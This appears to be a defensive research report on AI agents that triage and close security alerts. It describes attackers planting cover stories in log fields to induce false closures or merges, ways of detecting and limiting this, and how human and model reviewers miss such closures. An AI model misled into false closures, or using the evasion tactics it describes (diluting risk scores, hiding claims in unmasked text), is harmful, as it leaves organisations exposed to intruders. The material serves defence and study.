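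Repeating the masked decision solves much of this. Suppose each masked run independently has a 10% chance of escalating the case if the text doesn't matter, and a 90% chance if the text caused the closure.

| Flag the closure if | Unaffected closures flagged, out of 10,000 | Chance of flagging an induced closure |
|---|---|---|
| The only masked run escalates it | 1,000 | 90% |
| At least 3 of 5 masked runs escalate it | about 86 | 99% |
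| At least 4 of 5 masked runs escalate it | about 5 | 92% |

For the last row, the chance that exactly four of five unaffected runs escalate is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, and the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵. These sum to 0.046%, or about 5 in 10,000.

In real models, a few difficult cases account for much of the instability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that act as judges at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random, and found that 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's repeated verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still flipped. GPT-4.1-mini was unstable on only 7 of the 29 questions, but its flip rate on one of them was 50%. An alert that the agent closes half the time would pass the four-of-five test by chance about 19% of the time. The unchanged runs expose such alerts, since the agent will often escalate them with the text still in place.

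Both models are old, but newer ones vary too. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 were identical only 58.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures compare the full text, so two answers with the same verdict but different wording count as different.

The placebo addresses another problem, that a model may react to any edit. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) had a model assess the security of 200 add-ons for AI agents at temperature 0. Repeating the prompt changed 5.5% of the verdicts, while rewording it changed 9%. Sensitivity to rewording may also explain part of Canale's 10%, since flash-lite gave identical verdicts when Canale repeated the exact input.

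A failed agent task can also succeed on a rerun by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance fixed 6.9% of them. Shah therefore has the agent repeat a decision many times from the same starting point and reports how far the outcomes shift from the original run, with a margin of error. The method found the right cause in Shah's tests, but these used small artificial examples with a known answer.

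The cost is manageable. Canale paid about one US cent per verdict with Gemini 4, so masking and rerunning 10,000 closures once would cost roughly $100. The SOC could then run 10 unchanged and 10 masked repeats on the 1,000 or so cases whose verdicts changed, for another $200. The first masked run would miss about 10% of the induced closures. Repeating whole investigations with search tools would cost more.

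A customer may not be able to run the test if the vendor hosts the agent and withholds the model's instructions. *DriftNet* is designed for this situation and uses only the recorded steps, but it checks whether an agent has adopted an attacker's goal. It may miss an agent that closes a case because of a cover story, since that agent is still pursuing its own goal.

### Which text changed the verdict?

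If masking all the attacker-writable text changes the verdict, the simplest way to find which part was responsible is to remove one passage at a time and measure the effect. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this method to decide when an agent needs protection from planted text.

Wang and colleagues explain why removing one passage at a time can miss the text that produced an answer. If two passages are each enough to produce the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. An attacker could exploit this by putting the same excuse in a command line and a ticket. A SOC should therefore mask all the suspect text at once, then restore it piece by piece.

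TracLLM searches long inputs more efficiently. To find the five most important passages, it splits the input into ten groups, estimates how much each contributed to the answer, keeps the five that contributed most and divides those again. It repeats this until each group is a single passage. In one test of a question-answering system, it found 89% of the malicious texts. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Vendors of closed models generally don't reveal these weights, so a SOC could use this method only with an open model.

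None of these methods can show whether the influence was improper. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and either supplies her account number or leaves the agent to look it up. Both transfers are legitimate, but the second depends on outside data.

The researchers built 24 such pairs and scored how strongly each action depended on outside data compared with the user's request. With both scoring models, looking up the detail made the legitimate action seem more like an attack in all 24 pairs. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an action the user hadn't authorised. With the threshold set so that no legitimate action was flagged, the test caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

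In a separate test on matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were deliberately difficult, but the result is much less encouraging than those from AttriGuard's own tests.

Triage has the same ambiguity. If the engineer really was making an emergency fix, her comment might change the verdict as much as the intruder's lie. A changed verdict in a masked re-run therefore shows only that the closure depended on the text. To tell whether the closure was induced, analysts also need to know who wrote the text and whether its claim was true, so the ticket check belongs with the re-run.

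### Seeded test cases

A SOC doesn't know which real closures an attacker induced, so it can't use them to measure how well its signals work. It can use seeded cases, where it plants the text itself. For each one, the SOC simulates an attack on a test account or replays old logs, then gives the agent the same case with and without the planted text.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
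| Simulated attack | Any closure is an honest mistake | Closures beyond the rate without the text are induced |
| Harmless activity | Any escalation is a false alarm | Flags on correct closures show how often a signal fires without cause |

The harmless cases should use true comments like those engineers write. Without them, a signal that flags every mention of a ticket number would appear to work very well.

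Everything except the planted text has to stay the same between runs. Canale's software ensures this by drawing the planted text from a separate random sequence. *CoDeL* (2026), which trains a defence against planted text, also compares each attacked run with a clean run of the same task. It attributes an action to the attack only if the action doesn't appear in the clean run.

Verdicts can also change by chance. Suppose that in 100 simulated attacks, 12 escalations become closures and 4 closures become escalations when the text is present. The 4 opposite changes suggest that some of the 12 may also be due to chance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the SOC should run more pairs before drawing a conclusion.

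Measuring a signal's hit rate takes still more cases. If a signal flags 40 of 50 induced closures, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If the text works 17% of the time, as it did on Canale's first attempts against Gemini 4, getting 50 induced closures could take about 300 simulated attacks that the agent would otherwise leave open. Replaying stored logs is more practical than staging that many attacks on a live network.

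The SOC also has to keep these cases out of the agent's memory, its store of past cases, and any data used to tune detection. Otherwise the test could teach the agent to make the mistake it was meant to measure.

### How many flagged closures are induced?

Suppose a SOC closes 10,000 cases in a month and five of those closures are induced. A signal that fires on 80% of the induced closures and 3% of the rest would flag four induced closures and about 300 others. Reviewers would therefore receive about 304 cases, of which 1.3% are induced.

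The signal is still useful. Reviewers would expect to find about 26 times as many induced closures among the 304 it flags as among 304 chosen at random, which would contain only 0.15 on average. But almost 99% of the flags would be false positives, so a flag alone doesn't prove manipulation. Reviewing all the flagged closures would take 76 hours at 15 minutes each.

Reviewing only the closures that trigger two signals can shorten the list. If a second signal has the same rates as the first and is independent of it, both will fire on about three of the induced closures and nine of the harmless ones. But the signals are unlikely to be fully independent, because one honest habit can trigger several of them. An engineer who writes ticket numbers in commands, for example, might trigger both the check for attacker-writable text and the check for shared wording. If the second signal fires on 30%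 of the harmless closures flagged by the first, reviewers will receive about 90 harmless closures along with the three induced ones.

Flagging a closure whenever any signal fires would produce too many false alarms. Eight independent signals that each fire on 3% of harmless closures would together flag about 22% of them, or more than 2,000 cases a month. A SOC would do better to rank closures by the number and strength of their signals, then review as many as it has time for.

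These rates are invented. There could be no induced closures in most months, and then every flag would be a false alarm or an honest mistake. Finding honest mistakes is still worthwhile, and several of the signals may well flag more of those than anything else.

### The signals and the records they need

| Signal | Main records | Fires on honest mistakes? | How an attacker can avoid it | Evidence |
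|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason rests on attacker-writable text | Note, cited events, list of writable fields | If the agent relied on such text | Put the claim in a trusted ticket or document | Related methods only |
| No confirmation of an approval or maintenance claim | Change and ticket history | Rarely | Make a vague claim or get real approval | Canale's examples suggest it could help |
| Note shares wording with a log field | Note, raw fields | Sometimes | Use a claim the agent will paraphrase | Tested for instructions, not closing notes |
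| Few successful searches or no cited evidence | Searches, results, errors, citations | Often | Use an account with plenty of ordinary activity | Linked to honest mistakes in ALERT-BENCH |
| Merge of unrelated cases | Both cases before the merge | Yes | Choose a case with the same user | No known test |
| Downgrade without new evidence | Severity history, time each record arrived | Yes | Cause harmless activity first | No known test |
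| Fresh alerts after closure | Later alerts, links between accounts and devices | Yes | Wait or switch accounts | No known test |
| Unexpected identity or requester | Account and requester for each change | No | Manipulate the usual agent | No known test |
| Masked re-run changes the verdict | Everything the agent read, model version and settings | Sometimes | Put the claim in text the SOC doesn't mask | Similar methods tested on other agents |

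All of these signals fail if the agent can alter the records behind them. The design by Tsegai and colleagues keeps an append-only ledger, where software can add entries but not overwrite them. Ordinary code, without a language model, runs each search and records the result, so the model can't misreport the results. A SOC can do the same by having the case system and search software write the log, and by denying the agent's account permission to change or delete it. The log will also contain any text the attacker planted, so a language model that audits the log needs the same precautions as the triage agent.

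At a minimum, the log should contain:

- the alert and every field as the agent read it, with a mark on those an outsider could write to;
- the agent's instructions, model version and settings;
- each search, with its time range and the records it returned, and with separate entries for empty results and errors;
- the exact version of every ticket, document, past note or memory entry that the agent read;
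- the verdict, confidence, cited events and original resolution note;
- every change to the case, with the old and new values, the time, the account that made it and whoever or whatever requested it;
- a full copy of both cases before any merge;
- links from each closed case to later alerts about the same people, devices and addresses.

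## Can a second reviewer catch a false closure?

Second reviewers miss many false closures, especially if they see the agent's verdict first. In a randomised trial, security analysts working without AI missed 17% of malicious emails, but missed 46% when an AI had wrongly told them the email was harmless. Models that review verdicts have also done poorly. The best design tested on ALERT-BENCH missed very few attacks, but its reviewing agents never overturned a wrong closure.

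### People who see the agent's verdict first

Antipov's claim that analysts missed three times as many attacks after an AI gave a "safe" verdict probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's study of its own agent.

Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each of them 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it. The remaining 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved. Everyone could inspect the email, its attachments and screenshots of the linked pages. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

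The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created ten by changing the verdict on malicious emails to non-malicious and adding a reason written for a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the reason from a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Bono made sure nothing in the reason obviously conflicted with the email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these altered cases.

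| Email | Called harmless by analysts who saw the verdict | Called harmless by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent said so | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, but the agent said harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, and the agent said so | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but the agent said malicious | 46% | 52% |

Only the two differences for emails that the agent called harmless are statistically significant. The 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about 9 of 52, so the true ratio of the two rates could plausibly be from 1.4 to 5.

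No attacker planted text in this trial, but the false reasons resemble the note an agent might write after accepting a cover story. The reasons were plausible, and nothing obvious in the email contradicted them. Bono also told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. It was therefore reasonable to trust the agent, which makes a rare false closure hard to catch.

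Bono concludes that analysts needn't review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it and the reviews take time. That may be right if false closures are rare and nobody is trying to cause them. But the analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent had cleared, which automatic closure would have missed. The result could equally support hiding the agent's verdict until reviewers have reached their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

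Effort affects reviewers in other work too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Training may explain part of the gap, though cadets differ from the public in other ways.

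Analysts may overestimate their ability to catch a false closure. In a survey of 500 security professionals by Swimlane, a security automation company, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*).

People who discussed the problem at length were more worried. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations with SOCs. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, and a few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that after the model works well for a while, somebody skips a review because it's easier, and then keeps skipping it. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker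 sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision.

### What the reviewer reads

In the stolen-session case, a reviewer who reads only the agent's note sees an approved emergency fix and has no reason to suspect that the intruder made up the approval.

Summaries are a particularly weak basis for review. Pandey and Bhujang found them easier to distort than verdicts. *StateFence* (2026) points out that triage labels determine urgency, summaries shape what analysts understand, and recommendations guide containment. One planted claim can therefore affect several later decisions by people who never see the original text.

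Summaries can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* tested AI-written summaries with 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), summaries the model wrote without human help often left out critical details or contained factual errors.

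Banstola and colleagues built an agent for a university SOC. It could search the SOC's systems and draft a report, but a person closed each ticket. They compared the agent's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts tended to either keep a draft almost whole or rewrite it. In 59 tickets, the final text was at least 95% similar to the draft.

The agent judged 38 of the tickets benign, and the published counts imply that the analysts kept all 38 verdicts. In the seven cases where they disagreed outright, the agent had judged the ticket malicious and the analysts closed it as benign. They raised the agent's verdict on only two tickets. Because these corrections mostly moved towards closure, they offer little evidence that this kind of review would catch a false closure. The counts also don't show that the analysts missed an attack, since most alerts are harmless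 and nobody independently rechecked the tickets.

The analysts used the agent much more after it began attaching screenshots from the original sources. Ordinary software took the screenshots, so the model couldn't invent them. The screenshots make fabricated evidence easier to spot, but they help less against a cover story, because a genuine screenshot of the intruder's command line still contains the intruder's false claim.

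Expertise doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will spot a false closure. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a test, with a sample of ten, in which expert reviewers judged deceptive threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones.

### How one SOC samples its closed work

SOCs already have people recheck finished work. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how Expel did this before it let AI close identity alerts. Each day, a program randomly selected work from the day and night shifts. On a typical day, inspectors reviewed 20 of about 500 alerts, 5 of 30 investigations and all two or three security incidents. The sample sizes came from ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods.

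An inspector reviewed each item using a check sheet, with questions such as whether the analyst had taken the right action. The day's alerts failed if the sample contained more than four defects. The team also corrected each defect, recorded its type and looked for trends. For example, when inspectors found that analysts were investigating Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, Expel automated the investigation steps.

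This process is good at finding recurring faults, but its pass mark is lenient. If analysts had mishandled a fifth of all alerts and inspectors counted one defect per alert, the day's work would still have passed inspection about 63% of the time. Any single false closure had only a 4% chance of being sampled.

An induced closure could also pass the inspection, because the check sheet focused on whether the analyst followed the right investigative process. For example, the agent in the stolen-session case looked up the engineer's role and rota and wrote a tidy note. A check sheet for AI closures would need to cover who wrote the decisive claim and which separate record confirms it. The SOC could also add cases flagged by audit signals to the random sample.

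### When an agent checks its own work

A model can review every closure, which people can't do. The simplest method is to have the agent check its own verdict before finishing, but this step made verdicts worse in both ALERT-BENCH designs that included it.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by the review | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
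| Attack alerts caught before review | 116 | 121 |
| Attack alerts caught after review | 110 | 67 |
| F1 score before and after | 0.665, 0.550 | 0.669, 0.371 |

Self-Refine changed 73 closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, yet it caught slightly fewer attacks than before. Chain-of-Verification changed 79 escalations to closures and missed almost half of the attacks it had caught before.

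Tsegai and colleagues found that 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes came without any new record, so the agent was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already read. Reinterpretation would probably be a poor defence against manipulation, because the planted text and the reasoning that accepted it would both still be in the prompt.

### How AIDA reviews a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid this problem. It splits the work between three language-model agents and one ordinary program:

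1. The Strategist reads the alert and decides what to search for. It can request up to five searches per round.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs the searches and records the results in the append-only ledger.
3. The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the supporting evidence and gives its confidence.
4. The Adversary sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or for important information that is missing. It can't run searches itself.
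5. The Judge compares the verdict and the challenge with the evidence. It either makes the final decision or asks for specific missing evidence, which starts another round. It has to decide by the third round.

AIDA also requires more evidence to close an alert than the other designs do. The Judge can close an alert only if the evidence provides a benign explanation for the activity or the investigation is complete enough to justify closure. The agents' instructions state that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that finding no related activity doesn't prove an alert harmless.

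With the same model and alerts as the other designs, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 40.4% for Direct-Prompt, the best of the five common designs. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, and only about 12 of the escalations were false alarms, so the extra work for analysts was modest. AIDA cost about 11 US cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for Direct-Prompt. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, so it investigated closures more thoroughly than escalations.

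AIDA also did well on a second simulated attack, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

However, the low miss rate wasn't due to the reviewing agents. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times in the main test, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never overturned a closure or asked for another round. All seven false closures were the Strategist's mistakes, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge caught them.

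A smaller test with 54 attack alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50, but adding the reviewers reduced false alarms from five to one. The improvement in catching attacks probably came from the Strategist's instructions, which told it to treat closing as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones found little. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test those instructions separately.

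### Would AIDA resist a cover story?

The AIDA paper does not test planted text, so the 3.1% miss rate covers only mistakes made without that manipulation. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may decide incorrectly when an attacker has influenced the evidence, and recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

An intruder who relied on the agent finding nothing would probably do worse against AIDA. The Adversary might also notice evidence that a cover story doesn't explain, such as the unfamiliar address in the stolen-session case.

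But AIDA requires an innocent explanation before it closes an alert, and a cover story provides one. The Executor would record the intruder's command line in the ledger along with everything else. The Adversary would check whether the ledger supports the Strategist's claim of an approved fix, and it would find the intruder's words there. None of the published instructions for the three agents warns that an attacker may have written part of the evidence to mislead them.

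The Adversary could still ask for the change ticket, but the tested version of AIDA had no tool for looking one up. The one attack AIDA missed in the second simulation shows how the agents can all fail together. The Strategist searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, and both reviewers relied on the same incomplete evidence when they agreed with its verdict.

*SIEVE* (2025), a general defence against prompt injection in agents, has a related weakness in its second layer, which decides whether to approve an action. In all 19 successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow a task in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had completely replaced that task. The second layer approved the resulting actions because nothing in its input distinguished the attacker's task from the genuine one.

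### What makes a reviewer independent

If planted text misleads the agent with probability p, and the reviewer then accepts the false closure with probability q, the false closure survives with probability p × q. Estimating q requires testing the reviewer on cases where the agent failed, because a reviewer that is accurate on average may still fail on those cases.

Canale's attacker got Gemini 4 to close 17% of the attacks on the first attempt. If a second reviewer accepted 17% of those closures, about 3% of the attacks would get past both. If the reviewer read the same text as Gemini and accepted 80%, about 14% would. Both acceptance rates are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for a triage agent and its reviewer.

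Using a different model may lower q, but probably not enough, since cover stories written against Canale's two Gemini models also had some effect on Qwen3-4B. Hiding the agent's reasoning and verdict from the reviewer removes another shared influence, but the reviewer would still see the planted text, which could mislead it in the same way.

The surest way to improve the review is to give the reviewer evidence the intruder couldn't have written, such as the ticket's approval record or the engineer's answer by phone. The phone number should come from staff records, not from the ticket. A model could also judge the case after the words that excuse the export are removed, as in a masked re-run.

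Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues favoured having two people approve important work, and one described an agent whose job is to find another agent's mistakes. But human analysts, too, will often make the same mistake if they read the same note. The second analyst adds more by starting from the original alert and reaching a verdict before seeing the first analyst's. This is slower than approving a note, so a SOC might reserve it for the closures that would do the most damage if wrong.

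A fair test would attack the agent and its reviewer together. Canale considers prewritten instructions a weak test, so the attacker should be able to write cover stories, learn whether the case closed after review, and try again. Researchers could run each attack with and without the planted text, and with and without the reviewer, to count how many of the closures caused by that text the reviewer catches. They would also need to include harmless cases, because a reviewer that rejected every closure would block every false one but leave analysts with the whole queue.

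## Which limits on closing cases work, and what do they cost?

The best-tested limit is a fixed rule that determines, before the model reads an alert, whether the model may close it. Canale combined this rule with a confidence threshold in the simulated company, and Gemini 4 then lost none of 127 detected attacks. On new data, it lost four of 128. The limits only partly explain these low losses, because most attacks had raised several alerts and the model would have had to close all of them to lose the attack.

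### A policy that acts before the model

Canale's full pipeline handles activity in four steps:

1. Detection rules and statistical baselines raise signals. The rarest and most severe ones, such as a program reading stored credentials, go straight to analysts.
2. Ordinary software combines the other signals about a person, machine or service into a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is 0.9 or higher, the alert goes to an analyst and the model never sees it.
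4. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by judging it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. Analysts get everything else.

A new signal with weight w changes the risk score from r to:

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the model can still close the alert. A third signal of 0.5 raises the score to 0.9, and the model can no longer decide whether to close it. Signals from rules that fire often have less weight, and the score halves every six hours if nothing new happens.

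No language model calculates this score, so an intruder can't lower it with a cover story. They might lower it by triggering the same rule many times beforehand with harmless activity. Canale didn't test this, but a related result suggests it could work. When the simulated staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, detection of attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%, because the rule for unfamiliar programs fired so often that its signals hardly counted.

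| | First three simulated periods | Three new periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected | 127 | 128 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model says | 102 | 105 |
| Left to Gemini 4 | 25 | 23 |
| Lost | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False alarms a day with the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The new periods are the fairer test, because Canale generated them after finalizing the design. They contained no planted text, so all four losses were mistakes made without manipulation. Across all six periods, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 48 attacks left to it (about 8%). With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

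The adaptive attacker removed none of the seven attacks it targeted, but it had few opportunities. Only 8 of the 25 attacks left to Gemini 4 in the first three periods had an alert containing a field the attacker could write to. Seven failures are too few to rule out that the method is fairly effective.

### What the limits added

Canale also replayed Gemini 4's recorded answers with the limits removed. Without them, the model wrongly closed 4 of the 127 detected attacks and left analysts 3.3 false alarms a day. Requiring a risk score below 0.9 and a confidence of at least 0.9 before closing a case kept all four open but raised false alarms to 5.8 a day. Sending severe signals straight to analysts caught no further attacks with Gemini 4. Checking the risk score before calling the model rather than after changed no decisions, but it cut calls by 19% and avoided a wait of about seven seconds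 for the riskiest alerts.

The extra 2.5 false alarms a day would take an analyst about 38 minutes at 15 minutes each. That is very little work for catching four more attacks in four and a half days, but the simulated company suffers about 46 attacks a day. If a real company had one attack a week and the other rates stayed the same, the closing conditions would catch about one more attack a year and add roughly 900 false alarms, or 230 hours of work. Most companies would probably still accept that much work to stop a serious breach.

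Better detection helped more than any limit. In one simulated period, analysts still saw 37% of the attacks when Gemini 4 worked behind simpler detection software, and 67% with the full pipeline. Both versions left analysts with 3.3 false alarms a day.

### Why overlapping alerts protected some attacks

In the full pipeline, a signal about one person or machine also adds 40% of its weight to anything connected to that person or machine. The stolen session would therefore probably raise separate alerts about the engineer, the server and the customer table. Because of this overlap, Gemini 4 missed no attacks in the first three periods even though it closed many of their alerts, and the adaptive attacker gained nothing by getting two alerts closed.

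Spreading risk creates duplicate work. Canale counts "dossiers", each holding one day's alerts about one person, machine or service. A detected attack produces 4.3 dossiers on average when risk spreads, compared with 2.2 when it doesn't.

The protection also depends on closing alerts one at a time. Canale points out that a SOC with a realistic number of attacks would need to group its alerts into incidents, which the simulation doesn't do. In Defender, an agent that accepted one cover story could then close all three alerts together by resolving their incident. To keep the protection, a SOC would have to make the agent judge each alert separately and leave the incident open unless it clears every alert.

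### When the model is always 90% sure

A confidence threshold can help only if the model's confidence changes with the evidence. Canale replaced Gemini 4 with trained versions of Qwen3-4B, which a company can run on its own machines. Every training example had a confidence value of 0.9, and the models learned to output 0.9 every time. The threshold was also 0.9, so it never stopped a benign verdict.

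| Model in the pipeline | Attacks lost, out of 25 | False alarms left per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one round of training | 15 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, one round plus reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, two rounds of training | 0 | 10.2 |

A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved this, because any value above 0.9 would have blocked every closure, including the correct ones. The last model in the table missed no attacks because it closed only 74 of the 482 alerts it read.

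Stated confidence can be a poor guide even when it varies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is what Flash-lite scored, while Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, after calibrating it on alerts with known answers, but hasn't tested this. The method might not help much against a good cover story, which would probably raise that probability too.

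### Limits with less evidence behind them

The table below compares six other limits for a SOC that closes 10,000 cases a month. If a full review takes 15 minutes, each 1% of cases sent to a person adds 25 hours of work a month. The percentages are assumptions, and a SOC would need to replace them with its own.

| Limit | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves | Analyst time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
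| The agent only recommends | Closure on the agent's word alone | A false note that convinces the analyst | 2,500 hours for full reviews, 167 for one-minute approvals |
| A person approves closures for chosen severities or assets | False closure of a case about the customer table | An intrusion that raises only minor alerts | 125 hours if this covers 5% of cases |
| Closure takes effect after a delay and is reversible | An intrusion that raises another alert during the delay | A theft that is over in minutes | 50 hours if 2% of cases get another alert |
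| No merging without a shared user, device or address | Hiding a case inside an unrelated one | A merge into a case about the same user | About 8 hours if the rule sends 30 merges to a person |
| Fixed reason codes, each backed by a record that software checks | An invented approval | A real approval obtained through a stolen account | 50 hours if 2% of honest closures lack a record |
| The component that edits cases never sees untrusted text | Planted orders to close or merge cases | A cover story that misleads the component that reads the logs | 25 hours for each extra 1% of cases escalated |

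Each of these limits has to work outside the model, because planted text can lead the model to ignore a rule in its prompt. It is safer to give the agent no editing rights and have it send each proposed change to an ordinary program, which checks the change against the rules and then makes or refuses it.

#### Recommendations and approvals

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* rates assistive systems, which follow explicit instructions, as low risk and fully autonomous ones as very high risk and hard to audit. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. An agent that can only recommend can still mislead the person who decides, as wrong verdicts did in Microsoft's phishing trial. Fully reviewing 10,000 cases would take about 16 full-time analysts, which removes much of the reason to buy the agent. Spending one minute approving each case would take only one analyst,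 but a minute is barely enough to read the agent's note.

Requiring approval only for serious cases takes much less analyst time, but if the rule uses a case's current severity, an agent could lower the severity and then close the case without approval. The rule should therefore use the highest severity the case has ever had, and a person should approve downgrades too. The list of critical assets also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. These measures don't cover an attacker who raises only minor alerts, so the SOC should also require approval for a random sample of those.

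#### Delayed and reversible closure

Delaying a closure helps only if something happens during the delay to stop it. The agent could schedule the export case to close in 24 hours, and a new alert about the engineer or the server would cancel the closure. If no alert comes, the case closes without anyone looking at it, even though the intruder already has the customer table.

A very long delay would probably bring in too much harmless activity. Canale reports a similar effect when the half-life of risk scores rose from 1 hour to 24. False alarms increased from 9.7 to 120 a day as harmless oddities accumulated.

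Making closures reversible speeds up recovery from a false closure, but it doesn't help anyone discover one. To allow reversal, the case system would have to suspend unfinished tasks instead of cancelling them, and keep a full copy of any case that a merge removes.

#### Restricting merges

A rule about shared users, devices and addresses has to ignore any that almost everyone shares. Canale's software has a similar problem with busy services and popular datasets, so it doesn't spread risk through anything with more than 150 connections. A merge rule could use the same kind of cut-off.

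The rule would still allow the agent to merge the export into the engineer's own maintenance case. A SOC could prevent this by letting the agent link two cases but never merge them. Analysts would then see some duplicates, but the export would keep its own place in the queue.

#### Checked reason codes

A checked reason code sets conditions that must be met before a case closes, whereas a strict output format controls only the form of the agent's answer. If the agent chooses "approved change", ordinary software looks for a ticket that predates the activity, covers the same machine and action, and was approved by someone other than the account's owner. Without such a ticket, the case stays open. AIDA also requires an explanation before closing an alert, but it relies on a model to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

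This limit is weakest for closure codes that no record can confirm, such as "detection rule was wrong". An agent that can't support "approved change" might choose one of those codes instead, so closures that use them need approval or frequent checks. The limit is still probably the most useful of the six against cover stories, because it tests whether the intruder's claim is true.

#### Separating the reader from the writer

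In this design, one component reads the raw logs and fills in a short form with the account, the machine, the type of activity and any ticket number. A second component decides whether to close the case using only the form and the company's own records. An instruction planted in the logs can then reach only the first component, which cannot change cases.

However, the form can still pass on an intruder's false claim. If it has a field for the purpose of the activity and the reader writes "emergency fix", the second component receives that claim as an ordinary fact. Restricting the form to values that software can extract or verify is safer, but the SOC would then lose some details that prove activity harmless and would have to escalate more cases.

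### Should an agent close cases alone?

The first argument for closing alerts automatically is that SOCs receive so many that they leave many uninvestigated. Canale simulated two ways of responding to the same alerts. In one, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, software isolated whatever the model classified as malicious with high confidence and closed whatever it classified as benign, and people handled the rest.

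| | A person reviews every alert | The model's verdicts take effect automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |

At 15 minutes each, 76 reviews take 19 hours and six take an hour and a half. But the automatic version contained only about half as many attacks, and 2 of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity. Canale accounts for the human reviewer's delay but not for the attacks people miss, so the comparison may overstate how well they perform.

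CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that intruders are using AI agents to work faster and reach more targets, and that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has responded to numerous such incidents. Faster attacks are a strong reason to let an agent escalate or contain an attack quickly, but a much weaker reason to let it close cases quickly, because closing a harmless case sooner doesn't stop an intruder. Closing cases frees analyst time, and most of that benefit remains if the closure takes effect a day later.

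A wrong closure does the most harm when an analyst would otherwise have investigated the alert, because the SOC loses a good chance of catching the attack. It does little harm beyond leaving a false record if nobody would have read the alert anyway. Automatic closing is therefore easiest to defend for alerts at the bottom of the queue, provided the record shows that no person reviewed them.

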